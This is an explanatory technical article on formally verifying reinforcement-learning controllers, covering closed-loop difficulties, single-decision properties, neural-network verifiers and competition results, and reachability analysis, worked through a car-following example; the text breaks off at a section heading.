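# Formal verification of reinforcement-learning components, and what runtime monitors and fallback controllers must add

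## Why a reinforcement-learning policy is harder to verify than a classifier

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. Engineers have applied it to robot control, driving, energy systems and medical treatment planning. Training produces a *policy*, a function that maps the program's observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. A *reinforcement-learning component* is such a policy inside a larger system, normally with its weights frozen.

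Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system has a stated property, for instance that a car never hits the car ahead. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, often infinitely many, while a test covers only the cases someone ran. Researchers developed verification for circuits and ordinary software and later extended it to neural networks such as image classifiers. Policies are harder to verify than classifiers, mostly because a policy's actions affect the situations in which it must act next.

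### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes as a repeated exchange between an agent (the program that decides) and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and selects an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a numerical *reward*. The model consists of the possible states and actions, the transition probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of future rewards.

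Once the weights are frozen after training, the reward no longer affects the policy. The policy and its environment still form a *closed loop*, in which each action changes the next observation.

### A car closing on another car

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use an example small enough to work out by hand. A car follows another in one lane, and the lead car keeps a constant speed. Two numbers describe the state: the gap p in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. The action is how hard to brake or accelerate. Assume that full braking always reduces the closing speed by B = 5 m/s every second. (Their own experiments set B to 100; 5 is closer to an ordinary car.)

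Under full braking, the closing speed falls to zero in v/B seconds. It averages v/2 over that time, so the gap shrinks by v/2 × v/B = v²/(2B). At v = 10 m/s, braking takes two seconds and shrinks the gap by 10 m. The car can therefore avoid a collision only if the gap is more than 10 m, because anything gentler than full braking uses up more of it. At exactly 10 m, the bumpers touch at zero relative speed, which counts here as a collision.

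The *losing set* contains the states from which no sequence of actions can avoid a later violation. For this car, it is every state with v > 0 and p ≤ v²/(2B). The boundary distance grows with the square of the closing speed, from 2.5 m at 5 m/s to 40 m at 20 m/s, so a state can be in the losing set while the cars are still metres apart and no violation has occurred.

### What a verifier can answer

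A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is *complete* if it always finds a proof or counterexample when one exists. A verifier that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless, so users also want as much completeness as is feasible.

Many verifiers save time by using *over-approximation*, which means computing a set that contains everything the system can do and perhaps more. The simplest version uses intervals. If an input lies between 0 and 1, a neuron that adds 2 outputs a value between 2 and 3, so adding 2 to each endpoint covers every input in the interval. This method can lose precision when the same quantity occurs twice. For any x, the difference x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent and, for x between 0 and 1, returns the range from −1 to 1. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, the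 system cannot produce one, and the proof holds. If the set does contain a forbidden output, this may be a real fault or an artefact of the approximation, and the verifier cannot determine which from the set alone.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from *falsification*, a search for an input that makes the system fail. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the system has none.

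### One answer against a chain of decisions

A classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and cats can be checked against photographs that people have labelled, and the label it gives one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. A typical proof shows that the label stays the same for all slightly brighter or darker versions of one photograph, which takes one pass through the network.

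Little of this carries over to the car, because its policy determines which inputs it meets next. Test data recorded from a policy that brakes early would contain mostly large gaps and low closing speeds, and few of the small gaps at high speed that a late-braking policy meets. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that a policy can be robust to small input errors at every step and still break a safety requirement in the long run, because the errors accumulate.

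There is also no single correct label for each state. At a gap of 12.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, full braking is safe, and so is coasting for a tenth of a second, which leaves 11.5 m. The choice between them is a matter of comfort and fuel. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about supervised components. They found "safe" hard to define for a single pair of state and action, so they judge sequences of steps instead. They also replace the datasets AMLAS requires with a training plan, a test plan and a verification plan.

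A failure can also occur long after the decision that caused it. Suppose the policy decides ten times a second, starts with a gap of 12.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, and coasts for three decisions. The gap falls to 11.5 m, 10.5 m and then 9.5 m, and the third decision carries the car into the losing set. The policy then brakes fully at each of the next sixteen decisions, but the cars still collide about 1.55 seconds later at 2.2 m/s. An investigator who examined only the moment of impact would miss the mistake, because the policy was correctly braking by then.

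Verifying a chain of decisions also takes much more computation than verifying one. Landers and Doryab point out that verifying t successive calls to a network of n nodes is equivalent to verifying one network of t × n nodes, so the worst-case effort rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. The smaller of the networks that Teuber and colleagues trained for car following has 128 nodes across its two layers, so verifying sixteen successive decisions is equivalent to verifying a network of 2,048 nodes. Real verification runs take far less effort than the worst case, but this exponential growth is why tools for verifying single decisions are much more mature than tools for verifying long stretches of driving.

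### The loop matters more than the training method

All these difficulties arise because the component operates in a feedback loop, so they also affect controllers trained by supervised learning. Examples include a network that steers a car after learning to copy a human driver, and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that the field uses as a standard test case, which developers trained to reproduce a precomputed table.

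*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how mistakes compound when a policy imitates an expert. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If its actions did not affect later inputs, it would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. But one mistake can lead to states the expert never visited, where the imitator may err at every remaining step. The chance of such a mistake is about Tε and it can affect up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number is 0.1 in the first case and up to 10 in the second. The quadratic growth is a worst case, though it does occur in some problems. Growth is roughly linear if the imitator also trains on the states it reaches itself and a few good actions are enough to recover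 from a mistake.

Errors in execution can be worse when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. This happens even though the systems damp out disturbances by themselves. The theorem covers every algorithm that learns from recorded expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning. It leaves open some ways to avoid this error growth, such as policies that commit to several actions at a time or expert data that spread widely enough over the possible states.

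Recent driving models can perform much worse when they control a car than when they are scored on recorded data. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested such models on turns at junctions. On a benchmark that scores one four-second plan from a recorded moment, four of the models turned successfully in 86–95% of cases. When the same models drove in simulators, they passed 9–68% of the turns, depending on model and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The benchmark always starts the car on or near a human driver's path, and the model's errors cannot change that starting position. One model's plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from recorded positions, and on 12% when it started from positions it had reached on its own. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry, toward the model's weaker side, made it fail a fifth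 to a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

Scores for single decisions carry some information about how well a policy performs overall. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the distance between planned and recorded paths barely predicts how well a model drives. The rank correlation was −0.36 over seven methods, where a good predictor would come near −1. A newer score, which checks each plan for collisions and for leaving the road, reached 0.90 over eight methods. That is a small sample, and a rank correlation only measures how well a score orders policies, so the top-ranked policy can still fail often.

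### Network, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. For a reinforcement-learning component, the system is essentially the neural network.

Once its weights are frozen, a neural network is a fixed function, defined exactly by a finite list of numbers. A proof needs this function but not the reasons for its decisions. People call neural networks black boxes because nobody can read those reasons off the weights. The network's size makes a proof harder in practice, but it does not make the function uncertain.

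The environment model used in a proof is always an assumption about the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour is fixed and documented, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. In the car example, the model assumes a lead car at constant speed, 5 m/s² of braking, and exact measurements of gap and closing speed. If the lead car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², relative braking drops to 4 m/s² and the minimum safe gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s rises from 10 m to 12.5 m. A car 11 m behind then cannot avoid a collision, even though the proof contains no error and classes that gap as safe.

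The obvious remedy is a broader model that allows the lead car to do more, but this leads to false alarms. If the lead car may stop dead at any instant, a follower at 30 m/s needs a gap of more than 90 m, and the verifier will classify nearly every car on a motorway as unsafe. Seshia and colleagues expect the same problem in dense city traffic, where it may be impossible to list the relevant variables and a model broad enough to be sure of covering reality would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Most existing methods for policies therefore assume known or closely approximated dynamics, as Marzari and colleagues observe.

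The policy's requirement is easier to state formally than the classifier's. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what makes an image show a pedestrian, so researchers prove substitute properties of classifiers, such as that the label stays the same under small changes to the image. For the car, the requirement is that p > 0 at all times. Seshia and colleagues recommend this approach in general, stating the requirement for the whole system and leaving the learned component without a specification of its own.

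### What reinforcement learning adds

A reinforcement-learning policy has the advantage of training on the states its own actions lead to. When Gao and colleagues left such states out of their driving model's training, its pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points. But reinforcement learning also brings problems that a supervised imitator does not have, or has to a lesser degree.

One reason a policy is harder to verify is that its reward usually only penalizes collisions, while the property to be verified forbids them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), an agent receives 0.25 for each waypoint and a penalty of C × (1 + 0.1 × speed) for hitting another vehicle, with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s the penalty is 2C, so for any C below 0.125 it is smaller than the reward for one waypoint. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning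 for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the agent receives 25 for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle. On those two terms alone, driving has a higher expected reward than standing still as long as the chance of a collision is below 25/35, or 71%. The full reward has other terms, and methods for safe reinforcement learning often track violations separately and limit their expected total, but such a limit still permits some violations.

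Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 publications and found that most failed basic checks, including whether the reward tolerates more risk than people would accept. Thirteen of the 19 also rewarded following rules of thumb, such as staying near the lane centre, which can discourage swerving to avoid a pedestrian. A poor reward makes it more likely that the policy is unsafe and that no proof of safety exists, but it cannot make a proof false, because the verifier does not take the reward as an input.

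The simulator is another problem. Developers usually train the policy in simulation because trial and error on a real road is dangerous and slow. Imrie and colleagues ask them to show that the simulator reproduces real dynamics and covers the conditions of use. The simulator is a model of the environment. If the verifier uses the same equations, a mistake in them, such as an optimistic figure for braking on wet asphalt, will affect both training and proof, and neither will reveal it.

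Retraining also makes verification harder, because each round changes the weights and earlier proofs about the network no longer apply. Teuber and colleagues found that the larger of their car-following networks chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. They trained it further, with extra runs that started in the faulty regions, and repeated the cycle until the network passed everywhere except at gaps of under 8 cm. They could reuse their proof about the cars and their brakes, which does not depend on the weights, so each new check of a network took between 47 and 300 seconds. A component that kept learning in service would need a new check after every update, which is a practical reason to freeze the weights.

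## Stating a property and proving it for single decisions

The requirement that a car never hits the car ahead applies to a whole drive. The most mature verification tools check only whether the network maps any input in a given region to an output in a forbidden set. The claim that no input in the region produces a forbidden output is a *single-decision property*. Proving such a property doesn't require a model of the environment, although choosing a useful property usually does.

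### An input region and a set of unsafe outputs

Marzari and colleagues specify such a problem with the network f, a region X of inputs, and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The property holds if f(x) lies outside Y for every x in X. Any x in X with f(x) in Y is a counterexample.

Their example is a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The policy receives the lidar distances and some information about the goal, and it gives scores y₀, y₁ and y₂ to the actions forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. It must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Formally, X is a box around the readings the robot would receive in that situation. Each reading can vary by up to ε in either direction, to allow for sensor noise. The set Y contains every output in which y₀ is at least as large as both y₁ and y₂, so a tie counts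 as unsafe.

Here Y stands for the unsafe outputs, but Landers and Doryab use it for the permitted outputs, so a proof in their notation shows that f(x) always lies in Y.

The car example needs one more step, because its requirement concerns the gap between two cars and the network outputs only a braking rate. The policy again decides ten times a second. Let X contain all states with a gap of 10.4 to 10.6 m and a closing speed of 9.9 to 10.1 m/s. The worst state in X, 10.4 m at 10.1 m/s, is just outside the losing set, since full braking from there takes 10.2 m. If the car brakes from that state at 4 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the closing speed falls to 9.7 m/s and the gap to 9.41 m. At 9.7 m/s the losing set begins at 9.7²/10 = 9.409 m, so the car stays out of it by one millimetre. Braking at 3.9 m/s² would let the car enter the losing set. Every other state in X leaves more room, so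 a suitable Y is the set of all outputs below 4 m/s².

A verifier can now check the network against X and Y without any information about cars. But the 4 m/s² figure is only as reliable as the two-car model used to derive it.

### Which requirements fit a single decision

A *safety* property for one decision forbids certain actions in a certain region, as in both examples above. A *robustness* property requires that small changes to the input leave the action the same, or nearly so. Marzari and colleagues point out that the two can coincide. If the robot turns left at the central reading in X, robustness requires it to turn left everywhere in X, while safety also allows a right turn. If the robot had only two actions, the two requirements would be identical.

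*Monotonicity* means that when an input increases, the action either stays the same or moves in the expected direction. For the car, a higher closing speed at the same gap should never lead to gentler braking. This property compares two outputs of the same network, so to fit it into the form above, the verifier can treat two copies of the network as one larger network. X then contains pairs of inputs, and Y contains the pairs of outputs in which the faster approach gets the weaker braking.

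Task completion cannot be stated as a property of a single decision. Manganaris and colleagues explain how to express it in temporal logic, a language for requirements over time. A formula is true or false of a sequence of states. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every state, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some state. Whether the robot eventually reaches its goal depends on the whole sequence, because the same left turn could occur on a path to the goal or on an endless loop. The car's real requirement, that the gap is always positive, is also about sequences. Only a stand-in for it, such as braking at 4 m/s² or more throughout X, concerns a single decision.

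### Searching for a counterexample

A very small network shows how the proofs work. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU, the most common building block of the networks in this field, returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is the absolute value of x, but a verifier cannot detect this at the start. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, so Y contains all outputs above 1.5.

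One method writes the network as a list of constraints, adds the negated property y > 1.5, and asks a solver for an x that satisfies them all. ReLU consists of two linear pieces, which the solver can treat as separate cases. When x is positive, y equals x, which cannot exceed 1.5 because x is at most 1. When x is negative, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property is proved. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.95, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

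This is difficult because each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made the approach practical for small networks. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that issue turn advisories to aircraft. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

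Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can split a question into independent parts and work on them in parallel. A related approach, mixed-integer programming (MIP), represents each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi.

### Bounding all the outputs at once

The other method over-approximates the set of outputs the network can produce on X. If the resulting set does not overlap Y, the property holds. If it lies inside Y, the property fails for every input in X. A partial overlap is inconclusive.

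Interval bounds on the small network produce this kind of overlap. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies in [0, 2], which includes outputs above 1.5. No input gives an output of 2, since x would have to be both 1 and −1. The bound is too loose because x appears twice, as it did in x − x.

Splitting X at zero solves the problem. For x in [0, 1], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover X, and y stays below 1.5 on both, so the property holds.

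In *branch-and-bound*, the verifier bounds the outputs on a region and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the region and tries again on each part. It discards every part where it proves the property, and stops when no part remains or when it finds a counterexample. Splitting works because a ReLU whose input cannot change sign within a region is linear there, so it no longer adds error to the bounds. After enough splits, every ReLU is linear on each remaining part, and the verifier can settle each part exactly.

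Verification time grows with the number of parts. In the worst case, each neuron that can still switch doubles that number, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion parts. Splitting the inputs instead is practical when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, but doing the same to an image with 3,072 input values would give 2³⁰⁷², so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons. Because the verification problem is NP-hard, probably no splitting rule can avoid exponential growth on every network, but a good rule with tight bounds can avoid it on many.

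α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, gets tighter bounds by using straight lines where interval arithmetic uses constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without any split. Some error remains, since at x = 0 the bound is still 1 and the true output is 0. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer, and splitting is needed after all.

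The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, and the program adjusts the slopes step by step to make the final bound as tight as it can. The β part includes the conditions created by each split when computing the bounds. Both run on graphics processors, which handle many parts at once.

The competition results roughly show how much splitting helps. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

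### How far the tools scale

Marzari and colleagues compared solvers on the sensor-noise robustness of small policies, using one ACAS Xu property and policies for three control tasks. The tasks were CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Dubin's rejoin (bringing an aircraft back into formation). All the policies were fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions. Many solvers took similar times on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, bound propagation outperformed the exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN and a toolbox called ModelVerification.jl scaled best.

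The competition covers much larger networks, most of them image classifiers. Its regular track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%). Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including some that Reluplex had failed to settle, within a limit of about two minutes per question.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
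| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. The test was somewhat easier for VGG16, because some of its questions let only a single pixel vary and its time limit averaged 20 minutes, against 100 seconds for the transformers. The transformer benchmark also left out questions that simple bounds could answer. Even so, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons can switch within X and how tightly the verifier can bound the network's operations. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more neurons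 can switch, and the same property becomes harder to prove.

Harder cases are common among networks of ordinary design. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to make their robustness easier to prove, and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about them. It timed out on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% for the worst network. These tools can easily handle most reinforcement-learning policies that read a handful of measurements, but policies that read camera images are much closer to the tools' limit.

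A verifier can also give a wrong verdict. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the verifier NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on one benchmark of text classifiers. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and came second overall.

Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, which the organisers can test by running the network. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, because its makers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples. Some of ACT's lead may therefore come from false proofs, though ACT may also be better at transformers.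 In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Finding every unsafe input

A single counterexample shows that a policy is faulty, but not how much of X is affected. Some methods therefore compute every input in X that leads to Y. In the small network, if outputs above 0.5 were unsafe, the unsafe inputs would be those below −0.5 or above 0.5, which make up half of X.

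For real networks, exact enumeration is harder than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues classify it as #P-hard, the counterpart of NP-hardness for counting problems. The exact answer often consists of so many small regions that it can exhaust a computer's memory. Their comparison, which includes another aircraft collision-avoidance network, VCAS, shows how much time an approximate answer saves.

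| Policy | Method | Unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP bounds the unsafe region with linear approximations. RF-ProVe relies partly on sampling, so its guarantee is probabilistic. On VCAS it was about 20,000 times as fast as the exact method.

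Covering 90% of the unsafe inputs is enough for retraining on faulty regions, as Teuber and colleagues did with their car-following networks, but not for a shield that blocks the listed regions during operation and leaves the policy unchecked elsewhere, because almost a tenth of the unsafe inputs would get through. The shield needs a region that contains every unsafe input, even if it also contains some safe ones. Methods for computing such outer bounds exist, but Marzari and colleagues judge that they scale poorly to large policies.

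### Comparing two runs of the same policy

Robustness proofs usually cover a small box around one state, which someone has to choose. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prove robustness and monotonicity over most or all of the input range at once. They call these properties *symbolic* because the starting state is a variable.

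Zangooei and colleagues studied three policies. Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for the next few seconds of a video stream, CMARS distributes radio capacity among groups of mobile users, and Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data. One property for Pensieve is that a small rise in measured network speed must not make it lower the bitrate by three or more levels. The method runs two copies of the policy, one on a given state and one on the same state with a slightly higher network speed. Existing verifiers work best on queries that specify the chosen action, so the method checks each of the six forbidden pairs of actions separately. The property holds if no pair of related inputs can produce any of them, and the division into pairs introduces no approximation.

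Each question went to two or three solvers with a 600-second limit. Several counterexamples would worry an operator. In one lightly loaded state, changing CMARS's inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its allocation from 3 to 29 of 30 units.

When each of Aurora's nine inputs could vary over the middle 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full range, MIP found counterexamples to all three properties, and Marabou and α,β-CROWN ran out of time. With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each range makes up only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the volume of the input space. Real network traffic may well stay near the middle, so the proofs could cover a larger share of the states that occur in practice. An engineer who reads "proved for 70% of each input's range" should still check which states lie outside.

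Zangooei and colleagues found Pensieve easier to verify when they trained it with about 27,000 parameters instead of about 103,000. The smaller version earned almost the same reward, and the solvers left 45% fewer questions about it unanswered. Using more than one solver also helped. For the larger version, about 60% of the answered questions were solved by just one of the two solvers. Some questions that came out safe at one stage of Pensieve's training came out unsafe at a later one, so a proof may no longer hold after retraining.

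A policy can satisfy every property of this kind and still be useless. Zangooei and colleagues note that a network that always outputs the same action is perfectly robust and monotone. A car policy that never brakes has both properties, but if it starts 12.5 m behind another car at 10 m/s, it hits that car after 1.25 seconds.

### Rounding, memory and the next decision

Most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of every operation, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different outputs. Ladner and colleagues treat this as a basic difficulty in judging counterexamples close to the boundary of Y. Their rules specify one version of the software that runs the networks. They also do not penalize a tool whose counterexample misses the unsafe set by at most 0.0001, but such a counterexample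 does not overturn another tool's proof.

The results can therefore include contradictory verdicts. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and the verifier PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each contradicted α,β-CROWN on at least one question, but no tool lost points.

How much this matters depends on the output. If the car's network brakes 0.0001 m/s² more gently than in the proof, the car loses about 0.02 mm of its one-millimetre margin. When a policy picks the action with the highest score, even a tiny rounding error can change the action if two scores are nearly equal. A sensible precaution is to prove a slightly stronger property than necessary, for example that the score for "forward" is always at least 0.001 below the highest score. PyRAT can also account for rounding when it runs on an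 ordinary processor, though the deployed network may run on different hardware.

Sometimes the verified network differs from the deployed one in larger ways. Aurora originally used a smooth activation function that many verifiers do not support, so Zangooei and colleagues analysed a version retrained with ReLU, and their proofs do not apply to the original. Aurora also draws its actions at random around a value that the network computes, and the proofs cover only that value. Likewise, a proof that "forward" never has the highest score does not prevent the robot from moving forward if it picks actions at random in proportion to their scores.

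Policies with memory raise a different problem because a recurrent network carries a hidden state from one decision to the next, so its action depends on everything it has observed so far. A proof must cover every hidden state that a real history could produce, and Marzari and colleagues know of no good way to describe that set. If the verifier allows more hidden states than can occur, it may report failures that could never happen. Pensieve and Aurora avoid hidden states by taking the last few measurements as ordinary inputs. The verifier then also covers impossible histories, which can cause false alarms but cannot make a proof wrong.

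Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also base their output on a history, which can vary in length. They use operations that are not piecewise linear, which makes tight bounds harder to compute. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their makers had simplified them to make verification feasible.

A correct proof about the right network may still leave the system unsafe. Suppose a verifier has shown that the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more everywhere in X. From the worst corner of X, the car may arrive a tenth of a second later at a gap of 9.41 m and a closing speed of 9.7 m/s, which is outside X, so the proof does not constrain the next decision. If the network again chooses 4 m/s², the rate that was just enough a moment earlier, the gap falls to 8.46 m and the closing speed to 9.3 m/s. At that speed, any gap below 8.65 m is in the losing set,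 and the cars collide at about 1.4 m/s even with full braking from then on. To find this sequence, a verifier would have to follow the network and the cars together from one decision to the next.

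## Proving safety of the closed loop over a fixed time

*Reachability analysis* works from one decision to the next, computing a set that contains every state the closed loop of network and environment can enter from the allowed starting states. If this set includes no unsafe state at any moment up to a chosen time, called the *horizon*, no violation can occur before then.

### From one box of states to the next

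The simplest form of the method stores each set of states as a box, with one interval per variable. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle for a controller that acts at regular intervals. The verifier first bounds the network's output on the current box, using the techniques that prove single-decision properties. It then applies the equations of motion to the box, allowing every action within those bounds, and encloses the result in a new box. If the new box contains no unsafe state, the verifier repeats the cycle from that box.

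Suppose the car starts in the box used earlier, with gaps of 10.4 to 10.6 m and closing speeds of 9.9 to 10.1 m/s, and the network brakes at 4 to 5 m/s² everywhere in it. A tenth of a second later, the closing speed is between 9.4 and 9.7 m/s and the gap is between 9.41 and 9.635 m. If the network also brakes at 4 to 5 m/s² throughout this second box, the third box has closing speeds of 8.9 to 9.3 m/s and gaps of 8.46 to 8.72 m. The third box overlaps the losing set, which at 9.3 m/s includes every gap up to 8.65 m.

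The overlap alone does not show that the policy is unsafe. The network might brake at 5 m/s² in the corner that matters, but a single interval from 4 to 5 does not record how braking varies across states.

Two aircraft can also collide and separate again between two decisions. Clavière and colleagues therefore compute two boxes per cycle. The first contains all the states during the interval, and they compare it with the unsafe set. The second, which is tighter, contains the states at the end of the interval and is the starting point for the next cycle.

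If the horizon is too short, a system can be proved safe over that horizon even though a collision is already unavoidable. At a gap of 9.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car is in the losing set, where even full braking cannot prevent a collision. After one second of full braking the gap is still 2 m, so a verifier with a one-second horizon would prove that no collision occurs in that time. The cars would collide 0.55 seconds later. If the verifier also treats the losing set as unsafe, a proof ensures that the car can still avoid a collision when the horizon ends. The problem does not arise when the task ends on its own, as an encounter between two aircraft does.

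### Why the boxes grow

Each new box usually includes some states that the system cannot reach. The verifier treats those states as reachable in the next cycle, so the error compounds. For example, if a system turns a square with 1 m sides by 45 degrees around its centre at each step, the square stands on a corner after one step, and the smallest upright box around it is √2, or about 1.41, m wide. The verifier has stored only the box, so at the next step it turns the whole box, and the box around that is 2 m wide. After ten steps the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 m wide, although the true square has turned by 450 degrees and fits its original box again.

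A verifier can avoid this error by storing shapes that can tilt, such as polygons. A rotated polygon is still a polygon, so the rotation adds no error. But a feedback loop has a second source of growth, as the car example shows.

Suppose that, at a gap of p metres and a closing speed of v m/s, the policy brakes at v²/(2(p − 2)) m/s², the rate that would bring the closing speed to zero 2 m behind the other car, up to a maximum of 5 m/s². Suppose also that the initial gap is between 21.9 and 22.1 m and the initial closing speed is between 9.9 and 10.1 m/s. From each starting state, the required rate stays constant at a value between 2.44 and 2.56 m/s², and the closing speed reaches zero after about four seconds, when the gap is 2 m.

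A verifier that works with boxes combines every state in the box with every braking rate in the range. It therefore includes a car that is at the nearest and fastest corner of the box but brakes at 2.44 m/s², although the policy would brake at 2.56 there. The error is tiny at first, but it makes the next box slightly too large, which widens the range of braking rates. After two seconds the range is 1.7 to 3.5 m/s². After 3.3 seconds the box includes a collision at 4.8 m/s, and the verifier raises a false alarm, although under this policy the car never comes closer than 2 m.

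One remedy is to store the action as a function of the state, so that the analysis pairs gentle braking only with the states where it occurs. The straight-line bounds that made x cancel in the small network use the same idea. The other remedy is to split the starting box into smaller ones and follow each separately, which takes more computing time.

Clavière and colleagues relied heavily on splitting when they analysed ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They fixed the speeds at 700 ft/s for the equipped aircraft and 600 ft/s for the intruder. The intruder appears 8,000 ft away at the same altitude and flies straight. They split the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes and followed each for up to 20 decisions, one per second. Since there are five advisories, one box can lead to five after one decision and about 95 trillion after 20. They therefore merged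 nearby boxes with the same advisory so that no cycle started with more than five boxes. Merging keeps the proof sound but makes the boxes larger. When the proof failed for a starting box, they split that box into eight and tried again, up to twice.

After 12 days, the analysis had proved the networks safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was only about 75% when the intruder approached from the left or right. The analysis does not show whether the unproved states are dangerous or the boxes were too large for the proof to succeed.

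### Starting from the collision

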